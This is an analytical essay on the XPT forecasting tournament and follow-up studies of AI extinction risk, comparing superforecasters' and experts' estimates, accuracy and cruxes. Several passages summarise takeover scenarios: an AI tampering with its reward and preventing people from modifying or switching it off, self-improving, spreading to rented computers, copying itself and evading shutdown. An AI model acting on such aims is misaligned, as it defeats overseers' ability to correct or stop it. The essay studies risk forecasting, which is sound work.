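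The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. As a ratio, the gap on nuclear extinction (0.55% against 0.074%, about 7.4 times) is nearly as large as the gap on AI extinction. People who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of nuclear and biological risk. So at least some of the disagreement about AI probably came from a more general difference in how readily people expect disasters, which arguments about AI alone would not have settled.

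Superforecasters gave AI high priority for resources despite the low probabilities they assigned to its risks. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and, in a world that had so far spent nothing on catastrophic risks, $50 billion. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that in the later survey superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest. The Institute suggests that superforecasters thought AI deserved less money than nuclear risk overall but was short of funding at the time.

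Some readers suspected that the question materials had influenced the forecasts. Participants forecasting AI extinction could see a list of seven earlier estimates and surveys. Four gave 5%, and the others gave 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. A critic on a discussion forum thought the experts had stayed close to those figures and the superforecasters had been better at resisting them. The list may partly explain the forecasts, but both groups had it, and the superforecasters' median was less than a tenth of its most common figure. The list may also have lowered some forecasts. One participant, whose own forecast was 22%, believed that others treated Ord's 10% as the pessimist's number and did not want to go higher. The organizers could have measured the effect by showing the list to only half of the participants.

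Sampling error is also a problem, especially with only 32 AI experts. The Institute published 95% confidence intervals for its medians, and for total extinction risk by 2100 the top of the interval was two to five times the bottom, depending on the group. Those intervals are fairly narrow, but they only describe how far the median might move if the organisers drew another sample of similar people. They leave out each person's own uncertainty and any mistake that the whole group shares. A median can also look stable just because many people picked the same round number.

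The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two anonymous reviews of the report in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in July and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in August. In a later comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, The Unjournal said that the 2025 journal article seemed to reflect some of the reviewers' points but omitted several of their larger suggestions, including further statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal had asked a language model, Claude, to compare the versions, and acknowledged that either Claude or the reviewers might have got this wrong. The comment is weak evidence about why the article changed. The reviewers' request for further statistical analysis is reasonable, though, because many of the most quoted differences between groups are between medians of a few dozen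 people.

### The survey that assumed AGI by 2070

A low forecast of AI extinction could mean that the forecaster doubts powerful AI will arrive in time, or that they expect it to arrive and do little harm. The main tournament's results could not show which explanation applied, because it had no conditional questions about AI extinction. The organisers included some in a later survey, which 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered.

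They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world to a comparable extent. They also asked about "transformative AI", defined as AI whose economic effects push world output in some year more than 15% above its previous annual peak. The first row of the table comes from the main tournament and includes only people who answered the survey, so its figures are lower than the ones above.

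| Assumption and outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption; AI extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070; extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070; extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070; extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Transformative AI by 2070; extinction by 2200 | 3% | 5% |

According to the Institute's summary, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, while experts tripled theirs. If that is right, doubts about timing explain part of the superforecasters' low numbers but not much of the disagreement. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times theirs after it.

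The fourfold increase deserves less confidence than the Institute's summary suggests, because the two questions were worded differently. The main question specified AI as the cause and set the threshold of 5,000 survivors, while the conditional question was about "human extinction" and specified neither a cause nor a threshold. Taken literally, the conditional question should be compared with total extinction risk, for which the medians in the main tournament were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Each group's median was the same when it assumed AGI, so on this reading the assumption made no difference. Most respondents probably did have AI in mind, however, given how the question began, and the people in the two comparisons are not the same.

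Superforecasters' median estimate was three times as high for 2200 as for 2100, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. That left the experts' figure for 2200 a little over twice the superforecasters'. The experts seem to have expected an AI that could destroy humanity to do so fairly soon after it arrived, and superforecasters seem to have expected any such danger to unfold much more slowly.

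### People who predicted others well gave lower risks

In both groups, participants with higher reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts put AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts overall, and AI-caused extinction by 2050 at 0.08%, compared with 1.1%. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of their group's median.

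If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the distant future, this is a reason to favour the lower numbers. The Institute considers such a link plausible but says the evidence is insufficient to establish it. Superforecasters also had higher reciprocal scores than experts, but the Institute is particularly cautious about that result because the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

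Part of the pattern may arise almost automatically, because people tend to assume that others think roughly as they do. Karger and colleagues found that strong AI-risk proponents overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts for AI. If the organisers used squared error in plain probabilities, people with high estimates would tend to score worse whatever the true risk is, because that measure penalises an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. The best-scoring fifth of 32 AI experts is also only six or seven people.

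### The arguments in the rationales

The teams' rationales are in some ways more useful than the medians, because readers can check the arguments. The most basic dispute was whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time. Forecasters with low estimates doubted that larger versions of the systems of 2022 would be enough and expected that at least one more breakthrough would be needed. They also pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been wrong before, with one team citing the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Forecasters with high estimates pointed to growth in computing power and to systems such as PaLM and AlphaCode, which they thought most researchers in 2012 would have considered very unlikely by 2022.

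Most of the remaining argument was about how an AI could kill so many people. The low forecasters had a strong case on extinction. By their count, two million people live in the Sahara, and about ten thousand belong to peoples who have no contact with the outside world and do not depend on it. They argued that an AI fighting for control would have no more reason to hunt these people down than to exterminate raccoons. It would also first have to build up factories, mines and robots while several nuclear powers tried to stop it.

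The forecasters with high estimates replied that an AI would not need to hunt people down. It might release an engineered pathogen, start a nuclear war through military systems that its owners did not properly understand, or destroy something people need to live. One team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metals from corroding, and another imagined one that cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold. The forecasters also argued that an AI more intelligent than its makers could invent technologies that nobody had yet thought of. This argument is hard to answer, but it is also hard to turn into a probability because it would apply equally well to almost any outcome.

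The argument about remote populations is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than catastrophe, and superforecasters did give extinction a much lower probability. It is not evidence that AI won't kill a tenth of humanity, and it is irrelevant to a takeover that leaves most people alive, which the XPT's questions did not cover.

Teams also disagreed about whether an AI would have a motive to attack people. Some asked why it would do so when it could control them or use the far larger resources of space. The fullest reply came from a team that described an AI trained to maximise a reward. Such a system might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would try to modify it or switch it off, so the AI could protect its reward only by making sure that they couldn't. This argument doesn't require the AI to hate humans, but it does assume that the AI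 would continue to value the reward itself and could plan far enough ahead to protect it.

Much then depends on whether anyone would have time to correct mistakes. Some forecasters thought an AI could redesign itself, get better at doing so, and quickly leave human control behind. It might also spread to rented computers or find ways to do more with the ones it had. They noted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do simple arithmetic without being specifically programmed to, so other abilities might also appear without warning. The more optimistic forecasters expected safety research to improve because it was attracting so much attention, and thought that some AIs could act as checks on others. A sceptical team cited an earlier tournament run by the company Hypermind, in which forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related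 to safety.

Forecasters with low estimates also doubted that people would give AI control of anything dangerous. One team wrote, "A human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI." These forecasters argued that the benefits of using AI in nuclear command would not justify the added risk, and that governments would regulate AI as the danger became clear. Forecasters with high estimates expected people to hand over control gradually because it was efficient, and armed forces to do so to react faster. They also argued that companies under pressure to make money might cut corners, and that some voters and officials might ignore the threat because it sounded so odd.

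All of this reasoning predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the forecasts closed. One superforecaster who took part recalled that many of the others had dismissed recent AI progress as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress on questions that have since resolved. It is therefore fair to treat the superforecasters' 0.38% as their view in 2022, not their view today.

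It is less clear how much the superforecasters would raise their estimates. Faster progress undermines the argument that advanced AI is far away, but it has little bearing on the number of people in the Sahara or on what goals an AI would have. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters still gave only 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, so by their own answers, being wrong about timing alone would not have brought them up to the experts' 3%. Seeing what advanced systems do could also change their views on the other arguments.

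### Why so few people changed their minds

The participants exchanged millions of words and could earn money by persuading each other, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesian agents, who revise each probability by exactly as much as new evidence warrants. Two such agents who respected each other's judgement should at least move closer when they discover that their estimates differ by a factor of eight.

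Their explanation is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on long-range questions because the outcome was less likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that strong AI-risk proponents made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones.

The pattern fits that explanation, but an honest and careful pessimist would also produce it. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2045 has no reason to make extreme predictions about 2024. The superforecasters moved no more than the experts did, and they faced just as little risk of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100. Confirmation-seeking may well explain why both groups kept to their views, but it is no reason to think either group was closer to the truth.

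Participants' own accounts are more mundane. One wrote that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everyone had been working for months and the organisers no longer required people to post in the discussion. He later added that he thought bias on both sides was a stronger reason. Another had needed about 90 minutes for a single forecast on pandemics. Replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten most of his reasoning, and his teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A third had never changed his mind much in a comment thread and wished he could have set up calls. Half of the experts dropped out, so many superforecasters probably also had fewer experts to argue with than the organisers intended.

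The superforecaster who had encountered so much talk of hype thought the discussion mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, though it lasted nearly three months. The organisers had assigned each person at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more, but he would have preferred to focus on a few underlying disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who could not see how an AI would ever understand causality. After he recommended the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that person came to think the problem might be solvable. He suspected the person had other, similar doubts that never came up.

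Some participants criticised the quality of the answers more harshly. One recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right, and someone who forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. Another reported that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member thought extinction could happen only if God decided to end the world. The second participant also believed the organisers had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster.

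These are a handful of recollections from people who chose to comment online, and at least one other participant thought the best discussions came in the later stages. A few absurd answers would hardly change the median of 89 people's answers. Widespread low effort would be a bigger problem, because people who have not thought much about a question tend to keep their first guess or copy someone else's. It would also mean that the XPT tested persuasion less thoroughly than its length suggests. When the Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement again in 2023, it chose a much smaller group of 22 people and had them discuss only AI.

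## How the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its first check on the XPT's forecasts, covering 38 resolved questions about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Underestimating AI progress doesn't by itself show that the superforecasters also underestimated AI risk, though many readers draw that conclusion.

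### Accuracy across all the questions

The Institute reported that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.18 separates someone in the middle of the ranking from someone more accurate than 57% of participants.

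This comparison used experts' forecasts on questions in their own fields, where they should have had the largest advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the hope behind the XPT was to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction. On these questions, neither seems to have helped much more than the other. But with 38 questions, several of them on closely related subjects, the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage for either group.

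Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

The Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A made-up example shows how much such questions help an algorithm. Suppose there are 20 independent events, each with a true probability of 5%, and a forecaster gives 5% for each while an algorithm gives zero. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens, in which case the algorithm gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0025, despite having every probability right. Averaged over many such sets, the algorithm does only slightly worse, at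 0.05 against 0.0475.

So losing to an algorithm that predicted no change over three years is weak evidence of poor judgement, and participants had little chance on these questions to show whether they could tell small probabilities apart.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median can't correct an error that most of the group shares, and most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress.

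### The AI questions

Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. A fourth question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

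| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The two averages include the Olympiad. For the three benchmarks alone, they are 12.2% and 30%.

A benchmark score can take many values, so the first three rows presumably give the probability of a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached. Even a very good forecaster will sometimes give only 10% to what happens, but over many questions a good forecaster's percentages should spread evenly between 0 and 100% and average about 50%. Here all eight are below 50%, and the superforecasters' highest is about 20%. All four results depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so they are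 closer to one large surprise than to four separate failures.

The experts were surprised too. They gave the Olympiad result about a 1 in 12 chance, and superforecasters gave it about 1 in 43.

XPT participants also forecast how much would be spent on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses their answers as evidence about investment, one of the inputs to a model of future AI progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million. Researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines had assumed $1 billion for the most expensive training run up to 2025.

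In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, more than two months before the XPT closed. If Altman's figure is a fair guide to compute spending, the superforecasters' median for 2024 was already too low by a factor of almost three when they submitted it. His figure may include other costs, and companies rarely publish a breakdown. The error was partly about money OpenAI had already spent, which nobody outside the company could look up. But the question didn't require the experiment to be public, so forecasters should have allowed for secret ones.

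Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. For an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress, Open Philanthropy checked where each true value fell within Metaculus's predicted range of outcomes. The values were spread about evenly, so there was no sign of an overall bias towards predicting progress that was too fast or too slow.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly good. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI called the forecast of 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, fairly close, but it later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubles the miss. Respondents to this survey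 had an easier task than the XPT's participants because they were forecasting about a year ahead and OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

More recent evidence shows a pattern similar to the XPT's. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. He has a stake in this result, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

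### Where forecasters expected too much change

On climate technology, the XPT's participants made the opposite mistake:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The carbon capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. These errors are much larger than missing a benchmark score by a few points, although large proportional errors are easier to make when the industry being forecast is very small.

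Experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which may help explain why the two groups were similarly accurate overall. Superforecasters also expected carbon capture to grow quickly, which is evidence against attributing their AI errors to a general tendency to expect too little change.

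### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

The Institute had hoped to use the resolved questions to learn whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust. It measured the correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlation coefficients, which can run from −1 to 1, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Institute also sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and calculated each group's median risk forecast. More accurate participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates.

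The results are good evidence against a strong relationship between forecasting skill and risk forecasts, but much weaker evidence against a modest one. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and the many dropouts raised that threshold. Luck also makes a real relationship look weaker. If half of the variation in accuracy scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk forecasts would be measured as about 0.21.

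Accuracy across all 38 questions is also a rough measure of how well someone understands AI, since a person who predicted every AI result correctly could still have scored lower overall because of errors about hydrogen. Comparing accuracy on the AI questions alone with forecasts of AI risk would be more relevant, but there are so few AI results, and they are so closely related, that one lucky guess about language models could put someone near the top.

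The lack of a correlation weakens one argument for the lower estimates, which is that they came from the participants who best predicted others' forecasts. If that skill accompanied accuracy about events, the participants who were most accurate should also have tended to give lower risks, but the Institute detected no such tendency.

### Does missed progress mean missed risk?

The argument from missed progress to missed risk is easiest to assess by splitting the forecast into two parts. Let A be the arrival by 2100 of AI powerful enough to cause human extinction, and let E be extinction caused by AI. Then

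P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A)

Benchmark results are mainly evidence about P(A), and how much they should change P(E) depends on why the original forecast was low. Suppose one forecaster thinks A has a 40% chance of happening and a 1% chance of causing extinction if it does. Another thinks A has only a 4% chance of happening but a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does. Both therefore put P(E) at 0.4%. If rapid progress convinces them that A is certain, the first should move to 1% and the second to 10%.

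The superforecasters look more like the first person, since their median estimate was only 1% in the survey that assumed AGI by 2070. Moving from that figure to a much higher one requires assuming either that faster progress also raises P(E | A) or that people who misjudged progress probably misjudged the danger too.

If powerful AI arrives sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to control it and governments have less time to regulate it. Several XPT teams with low risk forecasts had relied on those responses, so the speed of progress matters to their argument even if they were right about everything else. The benchmark misses might also come from a habit of giving too little weight to things that have never happened. That habit would make forecasts more accurate on most geopolitical questions but less accurate on human extinction.

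Someone who can't judge the arguments directly might judge each group's risk estimate by its short-range forecasts. If they started out finding the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% equally credible, their own estimate would be about 1.7%. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, and giving the experts' estimate 3.7 times the weight raises the combined estimate to about 2.4%. Treating all four AI results as independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would count much the same surprise four times.

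Accuracy about short-term AI progress is doubtful evidence of accuracy about AI risk, though. Knowing how quickly language models will improve is quite different from knowing whether an AI could defeat armies, avoid detection, or survive an attempt to switch it off. Superforecasters may know more than AI researchers about how states and armed forces respond to threats. A high score on MMLU doesn't show that a system would seek power or could take it, and better AI could also help people defend themselves. Participants who were more accurate overall also did not give clearly higher estimates of risk.

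The experts also underestimated AI progress, which people who use this argument to defend the experts' 3% tend to overlook. If underestimating progress means underestimating risk, the experts' estimate should go up too, so the argument can't show that 3% was right.

The AI results are a good reason for superforecasters to expect powerful AI sooner, and so to raise their estimates of AI risk somewhat. Most of their disagreement with the experts, though, is about what such an AI would do and whether people could stop it, which none of the AI results above tested.

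The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, when the Institute plans to check whether accuracy over five to eight years is related to views on long-range risk. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Either result would mainly be evidence about P(A).

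## Studies built on conditional questions

The XPT showed that superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI and that months of argument barely changed their forecasts, but it had too few conditional questions to show what evidence would change them. If a forecaster puts the risk at 0.1% today, but at 1% if an AI system proves able to evade shutdown by 2030, the difference shows how much that evidence would change their estimate.

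The Forecasting Research Institute has since built three studies around such questions. Two were searches for nearer-term events that would change people's estimates of AI risk, and the third was about how much language models add to the risk of a human-caused epidemic.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The first study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran it over eight weeks in April and May 2023 and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

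The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved them. Because the Institute picked people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided forecasters or AI experts are in general.

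Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The rest of the discussion took place on an online forum. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, so the sceptics probably learned more about the other side's case than the concerned group did.

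The table shows their probabilities that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Sceptics at the start | Sceptics at the end | Concerned at the start | Concerned at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics had little influence on these changes. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. (GPT-4 had come out in March.) Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, and the last gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts,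 four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

### A very strict definition of catastrophe

In this study, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". For a collapse to count, world output had to fall below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population below one million, before 2100 and stay there continuously for at least a million years. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion.

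A typical AI takeover would not meet this definition, because many people and a working economy could survive it even if humans never regained control. The sceptics' very low estimates might therefore reflect only how hard it is to kill the last few survivors.

Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by asking for the probability that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. The sceptics' figure is eight to ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing everyone partly explains why that earlier figure was so low. But the groups were still 31 percentage points apart, more than on the original question, so they also disagreed about whether AI would kill most people.

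The check addresses the worry about survivors well, but not the worry about takeover, because an AI could take control without killing many people. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its definition of AI takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

### Four possible reasons for the disagreement

| Possible reason | The Institute's verdict |
|---|---|
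| The two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments or didn't understand them | Moderate evidence against |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | Explains little of the gap, on the questions tested |
| They expected different things in the longer run | Substantial evidence for |
| They had different worldviews that went beyond AI | Often connected to their disagreements about AI |

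Critics of the XPT had suspected that superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for worrying. At the end of the new study, both groups wrote down the best arguments on each side, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could describe the other's position much as its holders did. For example, the concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps, and the sceptics knew that the concerned group thought it was technically hard to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, a problem known as alignment.

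One reader pointed out under the Institute's summary that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that survival also requires many things to go right and some of them look unlikely. This argument mirrors the sceptics' own main argument, so the omission is fairly serious. Three of the 11 concerned participants also said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on both sides thought the others had misunderstood them. Still, 80 hours of reading and argument is far more than most people give the subject, and a few more hours seem unlikely to have closed a gap this wide.

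### Value of information

To find out whether different expectations for 2030 explained the disagreement, the organisers needed a way to compare cruxes. An event is not much use as a crux unless it has a realistic chance of happening and would change someone's mind.

Let U be an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and let C be the crux event. Participants gave P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), and the researchers worked out the remaining probability, since the two conditional forecasts have to average back to the original one:

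P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The value of information of a crux is how much its answer would change a person's belief, on average, weighted by how likely each answer is. The Institute measures the change by the expected gain in logarithmic score. If a person moves from probability p to a better-informed probability q, the gain they expect is

G(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

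and the value of information is

VOI = P(C) × G[P(U | C), P(U)] + [1 − P(C)] × G[P(U | not C), P(U)]

Take someone who puts the risk at 10% and gives the crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their risk estimate will be 30%, and if it doesn't, it will be (0.10 − 0.06)/0.80, or 5%. Moving from 10% to 30% is worth about 0.154, and moving from 10% to 5% is worth about 0.017. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044. The unit is the nat, the unit of information when the logarithms are natural ones. (The Institute uses base-10 logarithms, so the same crux would score 0.019 in its tables.)

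A value like 0.044 is hard to interpret by itself, so the Institute also compares it with the value of the best possible question, which would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%, that question is worth −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9, or about 0.325 nats, so the crux in the example has about 14% of the maximum value.

This percentage is the more useful figure for comparing sceptics with concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms partly because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. In nats, however, the change from 15% to 18% scores almost nine times as high. The change from 0.1% to 0.2% scores higher only as a share of each person's maximum, at about 5% against 0.8%.

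### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination measures how much closer two people's forecasts would be, on average, once they knew the answer to a crux. It is their disagreement now minus their expected disagreement after the crux resolves. For two forecasters, Alice and Bob, disagreement combines the log score Alice would gain by switching to Bob's forecast if Bob were right with the log score Bob would gain by switching to Alice's if she were right. To weight the two possible answers, the Institute combines Alice's and Bob's probabilities for the crux using the geometric mean of odds. A negative value means they would disagree more, on average, after learning the answer.

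Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely the explosion is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Once they know the outcome in 2030, they will agree almost completely, so this crux achieves over 99% of the maximum possible reduction in disagreement. The study's aim was to find real questions like this one.

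### The strongest cruxes explain little

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned 33 of them into forecasting questions. Everyone spent about ten minutes on each. They also asked four questions in more depth, with about an hour for each. The table gives some of the most informative questions, with each group's median risk estimate if the event happens and if it doesn't. The two medians in a pair can come from different people, so they don't average exactly to the group's overall forecast.

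| Event by 2030 | Probability: sceptics | Probability: concerned | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Concerned group's risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.8% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.4% |
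| Major powers are at war for a year or more | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.9% |
| Most people who have studied alignment closely accept a theoretical solution to it | 5% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2% / 23.8% |

The first question, about evaluations by the testing organisation METR or a similar group, would do the most to reduce disagreement. In one of its two versions, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, but for the median pair it would remove only about 5% of the disagreement.

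That pair went by the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If the evaluators find these abilities, Blake will barely move and Yael will go up to 30.5%, widening the gap. If they don't, Yael will come down to 19.4%. Blake and Yael's combined probability that the evaluators will find the abilities is about 22%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 percentage points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues give the reduction as 1.2 points, but they seem to have applied the 5% fall in disagreement measured by log scores to the gap in percentage points.

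The crux is useful mainly because the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without evaluators finding these abilities. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate tenfold if evaluators did find them, but gives that only a 1% chance. Some concerned participants would be relieved by such a finding, because they would think evaluators had caught the danger in time and governments would react.

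For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Sceptics would pay attention if superforecasters grew more worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their estimates at all. That question would move the median pair's estimates about 10% further apart. It is reasonable to learn from people whose judgement you trust, but if each side updates only on its own authorities, a change of mind on one side won't spread to the other.

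Several popular indicators had no informational value for the median person in either group, including US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release. Many participants thought 4% growth wasn't unusual enough to reveal much about AI. Others thought growth could be a sign either that AI was under control or that it was getting more powerful, and that the two would roughly cancel out.

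The testing question also shows that these forecasts are easy to misread. Someone who says the risk is higher if governments pass strict AI laws may think governments would pass them only if AI had already become frightening, not that the laws are harmful. Most participants seem to have answered this way, considering everything the event would reveal about the world, so their answers can't be used as estimates of whether a policy works.

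Some of the weak results follow from the starting numbers. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of holding a forecast of 1% or higher in 2030, because a larger chance would already put their current forecast above 0.1%. The study also tested each question separately. If the evaluators' finding came in the same year as a large increase in AI's efficiency and a deadly accident, a sceptic's forecast might change much more than the three separate answers suggest. The Institute found that no single question explained much of the gap, but it didn't ask about combinations, so it's unknown how much several together could explain.

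The answers were also noisy. The median concerned participant gave the METR question a 40% chance in the ten-minute version and 25% in the hour-long version, which was worded slightly differently. With 11 people in each group, few of the rankings held up when the researchers tested how much they depended on chance.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. This rules out the common explanation that the sceptics gave low risk estimates because they didn't believe in advanced AI.

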